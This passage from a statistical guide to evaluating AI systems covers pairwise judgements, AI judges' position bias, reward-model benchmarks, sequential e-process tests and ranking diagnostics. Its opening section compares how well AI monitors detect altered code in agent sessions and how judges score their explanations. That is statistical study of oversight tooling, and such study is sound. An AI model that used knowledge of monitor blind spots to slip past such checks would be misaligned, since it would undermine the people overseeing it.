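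With the graph, the evaluator can compare Luna and GLM-5.3 at the same false-alarm rate by discarding some of Luna's alarms at random. Keeping 19% of them lowers its false-alarm rate from 84% to GLM-5.3's 16%, and its detection rate from 94% to 18%. GLM-5.3 detects 54% at that false-alarm rate. The 18% is a minimum, because Luna might do better if it could rank its alarms by confidence. The evaluator can also add random alarms to GLM-5.3's until its false-alarm rate reaches 84%, which raises its detection rate to about 91%, close to Luna's 94%. GLM-5.3 is therefore clearly more useful when reviewers have limited time, but not when they can check nearly everything.

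These rates are imprecise. GLM-5.3's 16% is 8 false alarms in 50 sessions, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 29%. Fifty harmless cases are far too few to evaluate a monitor that must operate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because even a monitor that raised no false alarms in them could have a true rate as high as 7%.

### Rankings of monitors that depend on the judge

A monitor's explanation can be more useful than its verdict, since a user needs to know which decision to check and why. Scoring explanations requires another judge, whose errors then affect the comparison. In the main part of their study, Sun, Yan and colleagues had two AI judges, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, independently score eight monitors on six measures. The study used fixed rules instead of judges for three further measures, such as whether a monitor pointed to the right lines of code.

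The two judges ranked the monitors similarly, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 1.00 across the six measures. These correlations cover only seven of the monitors. The team left out GLM-5.3, presumably because it belongs to the same family as one of the judges. Even where the correlation was 0.89, the judges agreed on the top three monitors and differed only in the order of some lower ones.

The judges agreed less well on the scores themselves. For locating altered code, GPT-5.6 Sol received 0.535 from GLM-5.2 and 0.320 from Qwen3.7-Max, so scores from different judges should never appear in the same ranking. The judges agreed on the direction of the new method's effect in 40 of 48 comparisons. One exception was Luna's score on this measure, which the graph lowered from 0.385 to 0.355 with GLM-5.2 as the judge but raised from 0.275 to 0.310 with Qwen3.7-Max.

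Including GLM-5.3 changes the winner on some measures. With the raw record, GLM-5.2 ranked GLM-5.3, a related model, first at locating altered code, while Qwen3.7-Max ranked Kimi K3 first. The judges more likely disagreed because the two monitors were too close to separate with 100 examples per test than because GLM-5.2 favoured a related model. On a measure of how well the monitors understood the same changes, GLM-5.2 ranked Kimi K3 higher and Qwen3.7-Max ranked GLM-5.3 higher.

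Agreement between the judges makes a ranking more credible, but the judges could still share a preference, such as one for longer explanations. As with win rates, correcting for a shared preference would require human scores for a random sample of each monitor's explanations.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

A reward model's benchmark score matters only if it predicts how well the model works in practice. Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, do this for two common uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Most prompts have one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25% on those.

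In the first use, called best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The team used an open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, then had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for code and mathematics.

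A correlation this high is useful for ruling out weak reward models, but less useful for choosing among the best. It is high partly because the 113 models' benchmark scores varied widely. In a group whose scores varied a quarter as much, the same underlying relationship would give a correlation of about 0.40.

The benchmark predicted training results much less well. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Before training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought Tulu close to 60.3.

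The exceptions were reward models that did not match the model in training. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models, such as Llama Instruct, or had been trained on different prompts. In these cases, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark produced little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using that reward model directly.

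Later work on individual users' preferences found weaker links for both uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, both higher than those for two rival benchmarks. All the reported values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so these results can't show that any of the three benchmarks predicts usefulness, or that one predicts it better than another.

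When the choice matters, the evaluator should compare the candidates on the task they will be used for. This takes little effort for best-of-N sampling, because both reward models can select from the same sets of answers and a paired test can compare the quality of their selections. The evaluator has to check the selected answers independently, since selection inflates a reward model's own score for the answer it ranks highest out of, say, 16.

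Comparing reward models by training with them takes more compute, because each run is partly random and testing one trained model on thousands of prompts doesn't average out that randomness. If two reward models lead to results that differ by 1 point on average, and repeated runs with the same reward model have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 16 training runs with each. Malik and colleagues reported the best result for each reward model across various settings, which tends to overstate performance, especially for reward models tried with more settings. Small differences in these PPO results among the better reward models are therefore not a good reason to prefer one over another.

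## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Evaluators can prevent some errors by the way they collect judgements, which is usually cheaper than correcting them afterwards.

### Order and blinding

Suppose a judge has no real preference between assistants A and B but picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. If A's answer comes first in 280 of 400 comparisons (70%), the judge will pick A in about 168 of those and in about 48 of the other 120. That makes 216 wins for A and 184 for B, the same result as in the running example, although the assistants are equally good.

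If the evaluator recorded the order of the answers, they can correct for the imbalance by averaging A's win rates in the two positions. A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so the average is 50%. The standard error of that average is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if each assistant had come first equally often. If A's answer had always come first, no analysis could separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its position.

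The simplest safeguard is to choose the order at random for every comparison. By chance, A might still come first in 210 of 400 comparisons, which would move its win rate by half a point with this judge, but the ordinary standard error already allows for that.

Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring either system, but the bias still shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose a judge would prefer A 60% of the time if order had no effect, but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, A's odds of 1.5 are multiplied by 9 when its answer comes first and divided by 9 when it comes second. A then wins 93% of the time when first and 14% when second, or 54% on average, so the bias has cut its margin above 50% from 10 points to about 4.

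The evaluator can also ask for a verdict in both orders. In an invented example with 400 prompts, the judge prefers A both times on 140, prefers B both times on 108, and picks the same position both times on the other 152. Counting each of these 152 conflicts as half a win for each side again gives a score of 216 to 184. The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same two answers, so the evaluator should count them as one result and treat the conflicts as ties. The sign test on the remaining 248 prompts gives *z* = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.04. Treating all 800 verdicts as independent would overstate the evidence, giving *z* = 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02.

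Judging each prompt in both orders takes twice as many judgements, and here it lowers the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.0. Judging 800 different prompts once each, with the responses in random order, would lower it to 1.8. New prompts are therefore the better choice if they are easy to get. Using both orders makes sense when prompts are scarce, or on a subset of prompts to measure the order bias.

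A third approach is to add display order to the Bradley-Terry model as a covariate. *DIAL* (2026) does this for AI judges, and Arena does it for votes from its one-model chats.

Judges also should not know which system wrote which answer. Chiang and colleagues revealed the models' names only after a vote, and used keywords to discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. The same filter is worth applying to answers sent to an AI judge, although the judge might still recognize a system by its style.

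### How large position bias is

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured length and position bias in AI judges. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Length mattered most at first, with the longer summary winning 74% of the time. When the team kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that fell to 57%, and position became the main problem. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs on which they picked the same position in both orders ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

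The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the first both times on 7% and the second both times on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. These rates are probably higher than in most comparisons, because the summaries were so similar that the judges had little other than position to base a choice on.

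A judge's position bias can also change direction between tasks. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever came first on 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most one-sided judge on SummEval, choosing the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one.

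Stronger judges tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing one position departed from 50% on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The departure was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers expected three recent reasoning models to stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

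An average position bias near zero doesn't prove that order is harmless, since a judge may favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar problem with the order of entries in a scoring rubric. Even with the least biased judge, switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer to a prompt in 21% to 38% of cases. An evaluator should therefore randomize the rubric's order too, and measure position bias with the same judge, prompt layout and task that the comparison will use.

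### Whether to let the judge declare a tie

Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option to a simple request for a preference made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, even though the option gives a judge that sees no difference an alternative to choosing by position. The judges reversed their choices less often, but they often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one pair in 1,200 when the article came first, yet the share of pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed rose from 53% to 70%.

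The option to declare a tie worked better when the judge compared the summaries on separate criteria and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Adding both the tie option and the analysis to criteria-based judging cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Nobody collected human preferences for these summaries, so the extra ties may be correct or may hide differences that readers would notice.

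A tie button is sensible for human judges because it avoids arbitrary votes. A forced choice in both orders is a good default for an AI judge, since conflicting verdicts already identify the pairs it can't separate reliably. An evaluator who prefers a tie option should first test it on a sample in both orders.

### Which systems to compare

With ten systems, an evaluator can compare all 45 pairs, compare nine systems with the tenth as a common baseline, or compare each system only with its nearest neighbours. Suppose that the systems are nearly equal, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and there is money for 4,500 judgements. The standard errors of the differences, in rating points, are then:

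| Design | Judgements per pair | Systems compared directly | Systems furthest apart in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 100 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Common baseline | 500 | 15.5 | 22.0 |
| Chain of neighbours | 500 | 15.5 | 46.6 |

Comparing every pair is the best design here, because each difference draws on both direct and indirect evidence. With a baseline, the difference between two other systems combines the errors of two comparisons, so its variance is twice that of a single comparison. In the chain, the variance of the difference between the first and last systems is the sum of the variances of all nine links.

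For a chain with *k* equal links, the variance is *k* times that of one link. Each link also gets only 1/*k* of the judgements, so the chain needs *k*² times as many judgements as a direct comparison for the same precision. In the earlier ranking of W, X, S and Y, 100 direct comparisons of X and Y would carry about 3.5 times as much information as the 300 indirect ones.

The advantage of comparing every pair shrinks when systems differ widely in quality, because comparing unequal systems gives less information than comparing similar ones. It is then better to use most of the budget on closely matched systems, with enough links between strong and weak ones to place them all in a single ranking.

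Arena's original sampling rule favoured pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision (6,800 instead of 4,400). It took only 5% more to estimate the overall scores, so the rule saves few votes for a leaderboard that publishes only scores.

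### The choice of baseline

Many AI-judged benchmarks compare every system with one baseline, which keeps costs down and makes it easy to add new systems. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. Five AI judges compared all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 judgements in total. The team then ranked the models again using only each baseline's comparisons.

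With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. The resulting ranking reversed only 5 of the 231 pairs in the ranking from all comparisons. Using o3, the strongest model in the set, as the baseline reversed 21. When a baseline beats every other model on a prompt, the results don't show which of the others is better, and o3 did this on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The weakest models also made poor baselines.

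Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models receive different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 61% of prompts were informative with o3 Mini as the baseline and 45% with o3. A one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 informative prompts to detect a model that wins 55% of them. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A two-sided test needs 784 informative prompts.

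The choice of baseline affected agreement with Arena's human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the baseline's effect, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Still, evaluators who test several judges but only one baseline are neglecting a source of error of similar size.

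The recommendations that follow are practical:

- If the real question is whether a new system beats the current one, use the current one as the baseline and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With two or three systems, compare every pair. For three, this takes no more judgements than comparing each with an outside baseline.
- For a larger ranking, choose a baseline from the middle of the group. If all the candidates are strong, the baseline must be strong too.
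- Try out possible baselines on a few prompts. With only ten prompts and at least three models, the estimated share of informative prompts had a correlation above 0.86 with its value on the full benchmark.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

Evaluators can't rely on an ordinary p-value if they stop collecting judgements once a winner seems clear, because its 5% error rate applies to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose that two systems are equally good and the evaluator runs the sign test after every 40 judgements, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. Over ten tests, the chance of announcing a false winner is about 19%. Each extra test adds another chance for a random fluctuation to push the p-value below 0.05, and with no limit on the number of tests, one eventually will.

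An e-process solves this problem by treating the comparison as a series of bets. To test whether A is better, the evaluator starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each judgement by

1 + λ(*y* − ½),

where *y* is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.16, a win for A multiplies the evidence by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.92. If the systems are equal, the average multiplier is (1.08 + 0.92)/2 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If B is better, the average is below 1.

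The evaluator stops and declares A better if the evidence ever reaches 20. This keeps the error rate at or below 5%. If the evidence reached 20 more than 5% of the time when the systems were equal, its average at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. But no stopping rule can raise the average above 1 when every multiplier averages 1 or less. This limit on the error rate is called Ville's inequality, and it gives a threshold of 1/α for any tolerated error rate α.

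After the 216 wins and 184 losses of the running example, the evidence is 1.08<sup>216</sup> × 0.92<sup>184</sup>, or about 3.6, well short of 20. No other fixed bet would have done better, because 0.16 happens to be the best bet for an observed win rate of 54%. The evaluator can keep collecting comparisons, which would not be valid after a fixed-sample test with a p-value of 0.11.

If A's true win rate is 54%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

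0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 = 0.0032

per judgement. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 935 judgements on average. The fixed test needed 1,225 for 80% power. Individual runs vary widely. By a standard approximation, half would finish within about 720 judgements, but around a quarter would still be undecided after 1,225.

A test that lets the evaluator check the results at any time requires more wins. At exactly 400 judgements, A would need 227 wins to reach the threshold, compared with 220 for significance in the sign test. Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's lead. For the evidence to reach 20 after 300 judgements, A must have won at least 175 of them, or 58%, even if its true rate is 54%. An evaluator who needs the size of the lead should therefore use an interval designed to remain valid at every stopping time, or estimate the lead from new judgements.

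### Bets, ties and thresholds

The size of the bet strongly affects how quickly evidence accumulates. With multipliers of 1.08 and 0.92, the evidence would hardly grow over time if A's true win rate were 52%, because the losses would cancel the gains. If the true rate were 60%, the same bet would need about 234 judgements on average, while multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would need about 149. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore estimate the win rate from past judgements and adjust the bet as they go. This is allowed as long as the evaluator fixes each bet before seeing the next verdict.

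Since nobody knows in advance which system is better, the method runs a second e-process for B, with the multipliers swapped. In the running example, B's evidence has fallen to 0.02. If A is better, only B's process can produce a false winner, so a threshold of 20 is enough to limit that error to 5%. But if the two systems are exactly tied, declaring either one the winner would be wrong, and each error could happen up to 5% of the time. A threshold of 40 limits each to 2.5% and the total to 5%. The higher threshold raises the expected number of judgements at a 54% win rate from about 935 to 1,150.

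The higher threshold is appropriate when the two might be the same model under different names. Otherwise 20 is reasonable.

If the judge declares a tie, *y* is ½ and the evidence stays the same. The evaluator can also count conflicting verdicts from the two orders as a tie. The calculation assumes that if A is no better than B, each new judgement has at most a 50% chance of favouring A, whatever has happened before. Several judgements of one prompt can break this assumption because the first helps to predict the rest, so the evaluator should update the evidence only once per prompt.

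The order of the prompts can also produce false evidence of a difference. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and A always wins on the first 50 and B on the last 50. The systems are even overall, but the evidence for A passes 20 after 39 straight wins. Drawing each prompt at random from the target population prevents this.

### Choosing informative prompts

Some prompts separate two systems better than others. In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google showed how to sample the better prompts more often without changing the target win rate, using importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

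Suppose A wins 74% of the time on coding prompts and 34% on writing prompts, and the evaluator cares about both equally. A's target win rate is then 54%, but if 80% of the sampled prompts concern coding, its raw win rate will be 66%. To correct this, the evaluator weights each judgement by the target share of its prompt type divided by that type's share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for coding and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for writing. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.34, or 54%.

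In the e-process, the weight becomes part of the multiplier. The error guarantee holds no matter how badly the evaluator guesses which prompts are informative, as long as every prompt has some chance of selection and the evaluator records that chance correctly.

A bad guess can still waste judgements. In this example, the ideal share of coding prompts is only 51.6%, which reduces the expected number of judgements from 935 to about 806. Above a share of about 56%, the evidence for A tends to shrink, because the low weight on each coding prompt removes more evidence than the extra wins add. At 80%, the e-process would almost never identify the better system. When systems are close, the evaluator should therefore favour some prompts only slightly, and check the weights as well as the result.

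Nobody knows the true win probabilities in advance, so the Google team asked an AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to predict them. It read the remaining prompts and the outcomes of ten earlier ones, then picked ten prompts on which one system would probably win clearly. On three datasets, this method needed fewer judgements than random sampling in 57% to 59% of trials. Random sampling did better than two common alternatives, which were to choose the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes or those on which the two answers shared the least wording.

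### Sorting systems with few judgements

To rank many systems, the same team used the pairwise test inside a standard sorting algorithm. Merge sort can order 46 systems by comparing at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Each comparison continues until the evidence for one system reaches the threshold, and the algorithm then uses the winner to decide which pair to compare next.

The method also tolerates a higher error rate for pairs where a verdict would take many judgements and where the systems are so close that a mistake would matter little. The team replayed existing preferences from LMArena (46 models), from PPE, a smaller set of Arena votes (19 models), and from UltraFeedback (17 models), whose preferences are synthetic. The table gives the share of all available judgements that four versions of another algorithm, quicksort, needed to produce a full ranking.

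| Version | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate for every pair | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Higher error rate, same for every pair | 11.1% | 22.3% | 11.9% |
| Varying error rates, random prompts | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Varying error rates, chosen prompts | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

The full method used about 7% to 22% of the judgements. On the two sets of human votes, most of the saving compared with a 5% error rate came from accepting more errors. The second version, which tolerated the same average error rate as the full method, needed only slightly more votes. The experiments allowed an error rate as high as 99% for a single pair, so the evidence has to reach only 1.01 and one win can decide the pair. The full rankings are therefore good guesses, without a 5% limit on the error rate for each comparison.

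The rankings were still fairly good. On LMArena, quicksort's order agreed with 61.0% of the pairwise preferences, while a Bradley-Terry ranking from all the votes agreed with 62.6%. A random order would agree with 50%, so quicksort lost about an eighth of the full ranking's improvement over random. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 74.7% for quicksort and 75.0% for Bradley-Terry.

Prompt selection is also inexpensive. Gemini's predictions for the LMArena ranking cost about $70 and saved around 3,200 human votes compared with random prompts, or about 2 cents per vote saved. But the method works only when the evaluator controls the prompts. On a site such as Arena, where visitors write their own, the evaluator can choose only the pairs of models.

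### Rankings that leave some pairs open

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that ranks one system above another only when the evidence supports it. The result is a partial order, whereas a sorting algorithm has to place every system even when the evidence can't separate two of them. SERPANT runs an e-process for each pairwise hypothesis and keeps the chance of even one false claim below a set level at any time. It chooses the next comparison with a tournament-like rule that uses past results.

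This guarantee requires many judgements. With 46 systems there are 2,070 possible claims of the form "A is better than B". A simple Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold from 20 to 41,400, and a pair with a 54% win rate would then need about 3,300 judgements on average. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT the same number of judgements that quicksort had used for a full ranking, it settled none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6% on PPE and 37% on UltraFeedback. Many places in the full rankings therefore had little firm evidence behind them.

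For benchmarks that score each answer, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial order of models that remains valid as the evaluator repeats the whole benchmark. Model A may win the early prompts and model B the late ones, so the method fixes the bet on each part of the benchmark in proportion to that part's share of the whole. It also keeps dependent scores, such as those from the turns of one conversation, together in a block. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs.

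These results apply only to the fixed set of questions. The method also assumes that separate runs are independent, and that the blocks within each run are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't guarantee independence if the runs share a cache or another source of randomness. The evaluator can't detect this from the finished table of scores, so they have to know how the provider ran the models.

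### Finding the best few

A buyer choosing five of fifteen models for a trial needs to know only which five are best, not the order within either group. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents PACE, a method that saves effort by identifying the best five without ranking them. PACE starts with every possible set of five and eliminates sets as evidence against them accumulates.

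Suppose an evaluator wants to find the best two of three models, whose average scores so far are 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. To test whether the first and third are the best two, PACE bets that the second will beat the third on the next question. The first model's score doesn't affect that bet, so the evaluator may not need to run that model. Comparing two models on the same question also cancels the effect of difficulty common to both, as in any paired analysis.

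In tests with 15 models on six benchmarks, PACE found the top five with 36% to 38% fewer model answers than an earlier method that also stops testing models once their status is clear. Deciding whether one particular model belonged in a top group took 46% to 68% fewer answers. PACE assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population, and like SERPANT, it controls errors no matter when testing stops.

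PACE may never stop if the fifth and sixth models are tied, and the pairwise e-process may never stop if A and B are equally good. An evaluator therefore needs a maximum budget as well as a threshold. If the budget runs out without a winner, the comparison is undecided, but the evaluator can collect more judgements later and continue from the existing evidence.

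## Checks that expose an unreliable estimate

Statistical software will print scores and confidence intervals for almost any table of judgements, including tables that can't support them. A few quick checks catch most of these cases. More data fixes only some of the problems they find, while others require using a different model or withholding a verdict.

### Missing links and perfect records

A system with a perfect record has no finite Bradley-Terry score. For example, if a new assistant wins all 20 of its comparisons with an established one, a fitting program will usually stop after a set number of steps and print a large score that depends on when it stopped.

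You can check a whole ranking for this problem by drawing an arrow from each system to every system it has beaten at least once. If ties count as half-wins, a tie gives an arrow in both directions. The scores are finite and unique only if you can follow arrows from every system to every other, a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. The condition fails if the systems split into two groups with no comparisons between them, or if one group has won every comparison with the rest. Standard network software can find such groups in one step.

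The usual remedy for a perfect record is a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a typical version, which subtracts λ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior under which scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2λ). For the 20–0 record, the choice of λ largely determines the result:

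| λ | Standard deviation of scores under the prior | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | infinite |
| 0.01 | 1,230 points | 1,010 points |
| 0.1 | 390 points | 680 points |
| 1 | 120 points | 370 points |

An evaluator can choose λ by looking at how widely scores vary among similar systems, but should still report how much the result depends on that choice. With plenty of balanced data, the choice hardly matters. In the running example of 216 wins to 184, even a λ of 1 changes A's 28-point lead by less than half a point.

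The 20 wins do set a lower limit on the lead. The Wilson interval for the win rate starts at 84%, which corresponds to about 290 points. To learn more, the evaluator should compare the new assistant with opponents that can sometimes beat it.

A penalty is more dangerous when two groups of systems have no comparisons between them, because the penalized fit still produces a complete ranking. It does this by giving each group an average score of zero. If three leading models have been compared only with each other, and the same is true of three old, small models, the best small model will probably rank above the worst leading one. Fixing this requires enough new comparisons between the groups. If the only comparisons between them are eight between one pair of systems, split 7–1, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 186 points.

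### Cycles and poor fit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Each system wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry scores are equal and the model predicts 50–50 for every pair. A chi-square test measures the misfit by summing (observed − predicted)²/predicted over the counts. Each pair contributes 2 × 10²/50 = 4, so the three pairs total 12.

The model fits three win rates using two score differences, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the model were right, a total of 12 or more would occur about once in 2,000 times. More votes would only strengthen the rejection. The evaluator should publish the three pairwise results without ranking the systems.

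A cycle on its own proves little. If three systems are equally good, there are eight equally likely patterns of pairwise wins, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will show a cycle by chance. With only 10 comparisons per pair, a cycle in which each pair splits 6–4 gives a chi-square of 1.2, which chance could easily produce.

The model can also fit poorly without a cycle. In the earlier example of users who disagree, A beats B 60% of the time, while the fitted scores predict 42%. With 100 comparisons of that pair, this discrepancy adds 13 to the chi-square.

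In a very large sample the test will reject almost any model, so the size of the errors matters too. A cycle of 51–49 results with 10,000 votes per pair also gives a chi-square of 12, but the predictions are wrong by only one percentage point, and most readers would not need a different model for an error that small. When many pairs have only a handful of votes, the chi-square approximation is poor, and the evaluator should compare the chi-square total with totals from data simulated under the fitted model.

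### How often AI judges contradict themselves

If a judge gives one verdict on every pair of *n* items, there is a quick way to count the cycles. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so

cycles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1)/2.

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of a judge's cycles to the largest possible number of cycles. It is 1 for a judge with no cycles and 0 for one with as many as possible.

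AI judges usually produce few cycles. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare every pair of 80 responses from a political-science study. The comparisons contained 639 cycles in 82,160 triples (0.8%), for a coefficient of 0.97. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of triples after removing verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, but this also removes many of the close comparisons in which cycles are most likely.

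Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, checked individual documents for cycles. Four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one. On fluency, one judge produced a cycle on 67% of the articles.

The second set of figures is less alarming than it looks, because eight summaries form 56 triples, and a cycle rate of just 1%, spread evenly, would leave at least one cycle in about 43% of articles. The extreme cases are more informative. On one article, 30% of Mistral Small's triples were cycles, more than the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. An evaluator should send such articles to human judges. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles improved agreement with the human ranking for one judge, reduced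 it for another and left it unchanged for the other two.

Stronger judges seem to give fewer contradictory judgements. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

But a judge that produces no cycles can still be useless. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that picks a random order at the start of each run and sticks to it, so it never contradicts itself within a run but no two runs agree. In tests with three AI models prioritizing people for housing support and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole ranking as well as count cycles. Neither check can detect a judge that is consistently biased.

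### When one ranking is the wrong model

Cycles can also arise from a mix of several consistent rankings. Suppose a third of judges rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If 40% of verdicts are coin tosses, each of these rates falls to 60%, as in the example above.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that something similar happens inside a single AI model. They had seven open models compare 50 items on each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or the larger city. If the choices came from one ranking with random noise, a model that usually preferred X to Y and Y to Z would prefer X to Z at least as often as it made either of those choices. For nearly every model and task, the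 choices violated this rule by more than chance could explain. Fixing the prompt and the order of the items did not remove the violations.

Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of the verdicts. It often predicted held-out choices better than a single set of scores did. But for 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking, so something else must explain the violations in those cases.

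In comparisons of AI systems, a mixture is most useful when it matches groups that the evaluator can identify, such as programmers and novelists, because the evaluator can then rank the systems separately for each group. Without information about the groups, many mixtures can fit the same pairwise win rates, so a good fit doesn't show that the groups exist.

### Uneven weights

Weighted judgements carry less information than their number suggests. If the weights are unrelated to the verdicts, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of one judgement times Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)². For equal weights that factor is 1/*n*, so its inverse gives the effective sample size:

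(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

Suppose 40 judgements have a weight of 10 and 360 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 760 and their squares to 4,360, so the effective sample size is 760²/4,360, or about 132. Near an even split, the standard error of the win rate is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 400 equally weighted judgements.

The effective sample size can miss the worst problems because it is calculated only from the weights in the sample. Suppose legal prompts make up 10% of the target but only 0.1% of the prompts drawn, so each has a weight of 100. With 400 draws, there is a 67% chance of getting no legal prompts. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 400, the maximum, even though a tenth of the target is missing. If one legal prompt is drawn, the effective sample size drops to about 20.

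One safeguard is to check that the average importance weight is close to 1. Without any legal prompts it is 0.90.

The Pareto tail diagnostic, which the statistician Aki Vehtari and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the largest weights to check whether even larger ones are likely. For 400 judgements, it fits a Pareto distribution to the 60 largest weights. In such a distribution, the share of weights above a large value *w* falls in proportion to *w*<sup>−1/*k*</sup>, so doubling *w* cuts the share to a quarter if *k* is 0.5, but only to half if *k* is 1. When *k* is above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, so the usual standard error becomes unreliable. In practice, estimates often remain usable up to a *k* of about 0.7, or about 0.62 with only 400 judgements.

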